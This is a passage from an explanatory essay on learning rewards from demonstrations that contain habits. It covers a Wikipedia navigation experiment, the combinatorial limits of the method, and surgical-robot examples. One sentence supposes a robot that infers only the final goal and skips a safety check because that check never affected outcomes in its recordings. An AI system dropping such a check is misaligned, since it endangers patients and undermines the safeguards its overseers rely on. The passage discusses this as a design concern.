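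About 150 routines fitted best. They halved the negative log-likelihood of the training paths, so a path with a probability of one in 10,000 under the simpler model would typically rise to one in 100. The test was to pick the player's real target over a random article equally far from the current page, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy rose from 62 to 66 per cent, close to a method that compares the articles' text but below the best earlier results, which relied on hand-made features.

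This is modest evidence that people navigate by familiar landmarks. The routines also gave the model information about article popularity that the simpler model lacked, so some of the gain may come from that. The game fixes the form of the reward in advance and leaves only the target unknown, so inferring the reward is much easier than finding out what someone wants from a surgical procedure.

The method cannot currently handle larger problems. If any later state on a path could be the end of a routine, a path of 10 steps has at least 512 explanations, and every extra step doubles that number. The number of possible routines grows even faster. A routine that picks one of four directions in each of the taxi's 25 cells can take about $10^{15}$ forms. Cundy and Filan print this count as $|S|^{|A|}$, but it should be $|A|^{|S|}$, with one choice of action for every state. They say their simple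 sampling method would not cope if it had to infer the 150 routines of the Wikipedia test.

The model can also make the opposite error and mistake a real sub-goal for a habit. In the corridor, the visit to cell 1 is a real errand, but a learner that allows for a habit of going there could attribute the visit to that habit and send the robot straight to cell 5. Recordings made after a shortcut opens would help. A person who switches to a new side door was only using the hall to get somewhere else, but one who still walks through the hall may need something there or may just be used to the old route.

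### When the means are enough

For a robot that repeats a fixed procedure, the distinction may not matter. In gauze tensioning, for example, the gauze always hangs from the same two clips, a shorter method is unlikely to appear, and the surgeon wants the robot to reach, grip, lift and pull. The final result may also appear too late to train on, as the scar does after surgical stitching. In other tasks, the sub-goals are part of what the person wants. Krishnan and colleagues mention assembly, where the product isn't finished until every component is in place.

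A fixed procedure can also serve purposes that the reward leaves out. For example, a robot that inferred only the final goal might skip a safety check because the check never affected the outcome in the recordings.

This defence is weakest when the robot works in new surroundings, and handling new surroundings is one of the main reasons to learn a reward instead of copying actions. Before the robot moves to a room with a different layout, someone who knows the task should mark which stages the robot may skip.
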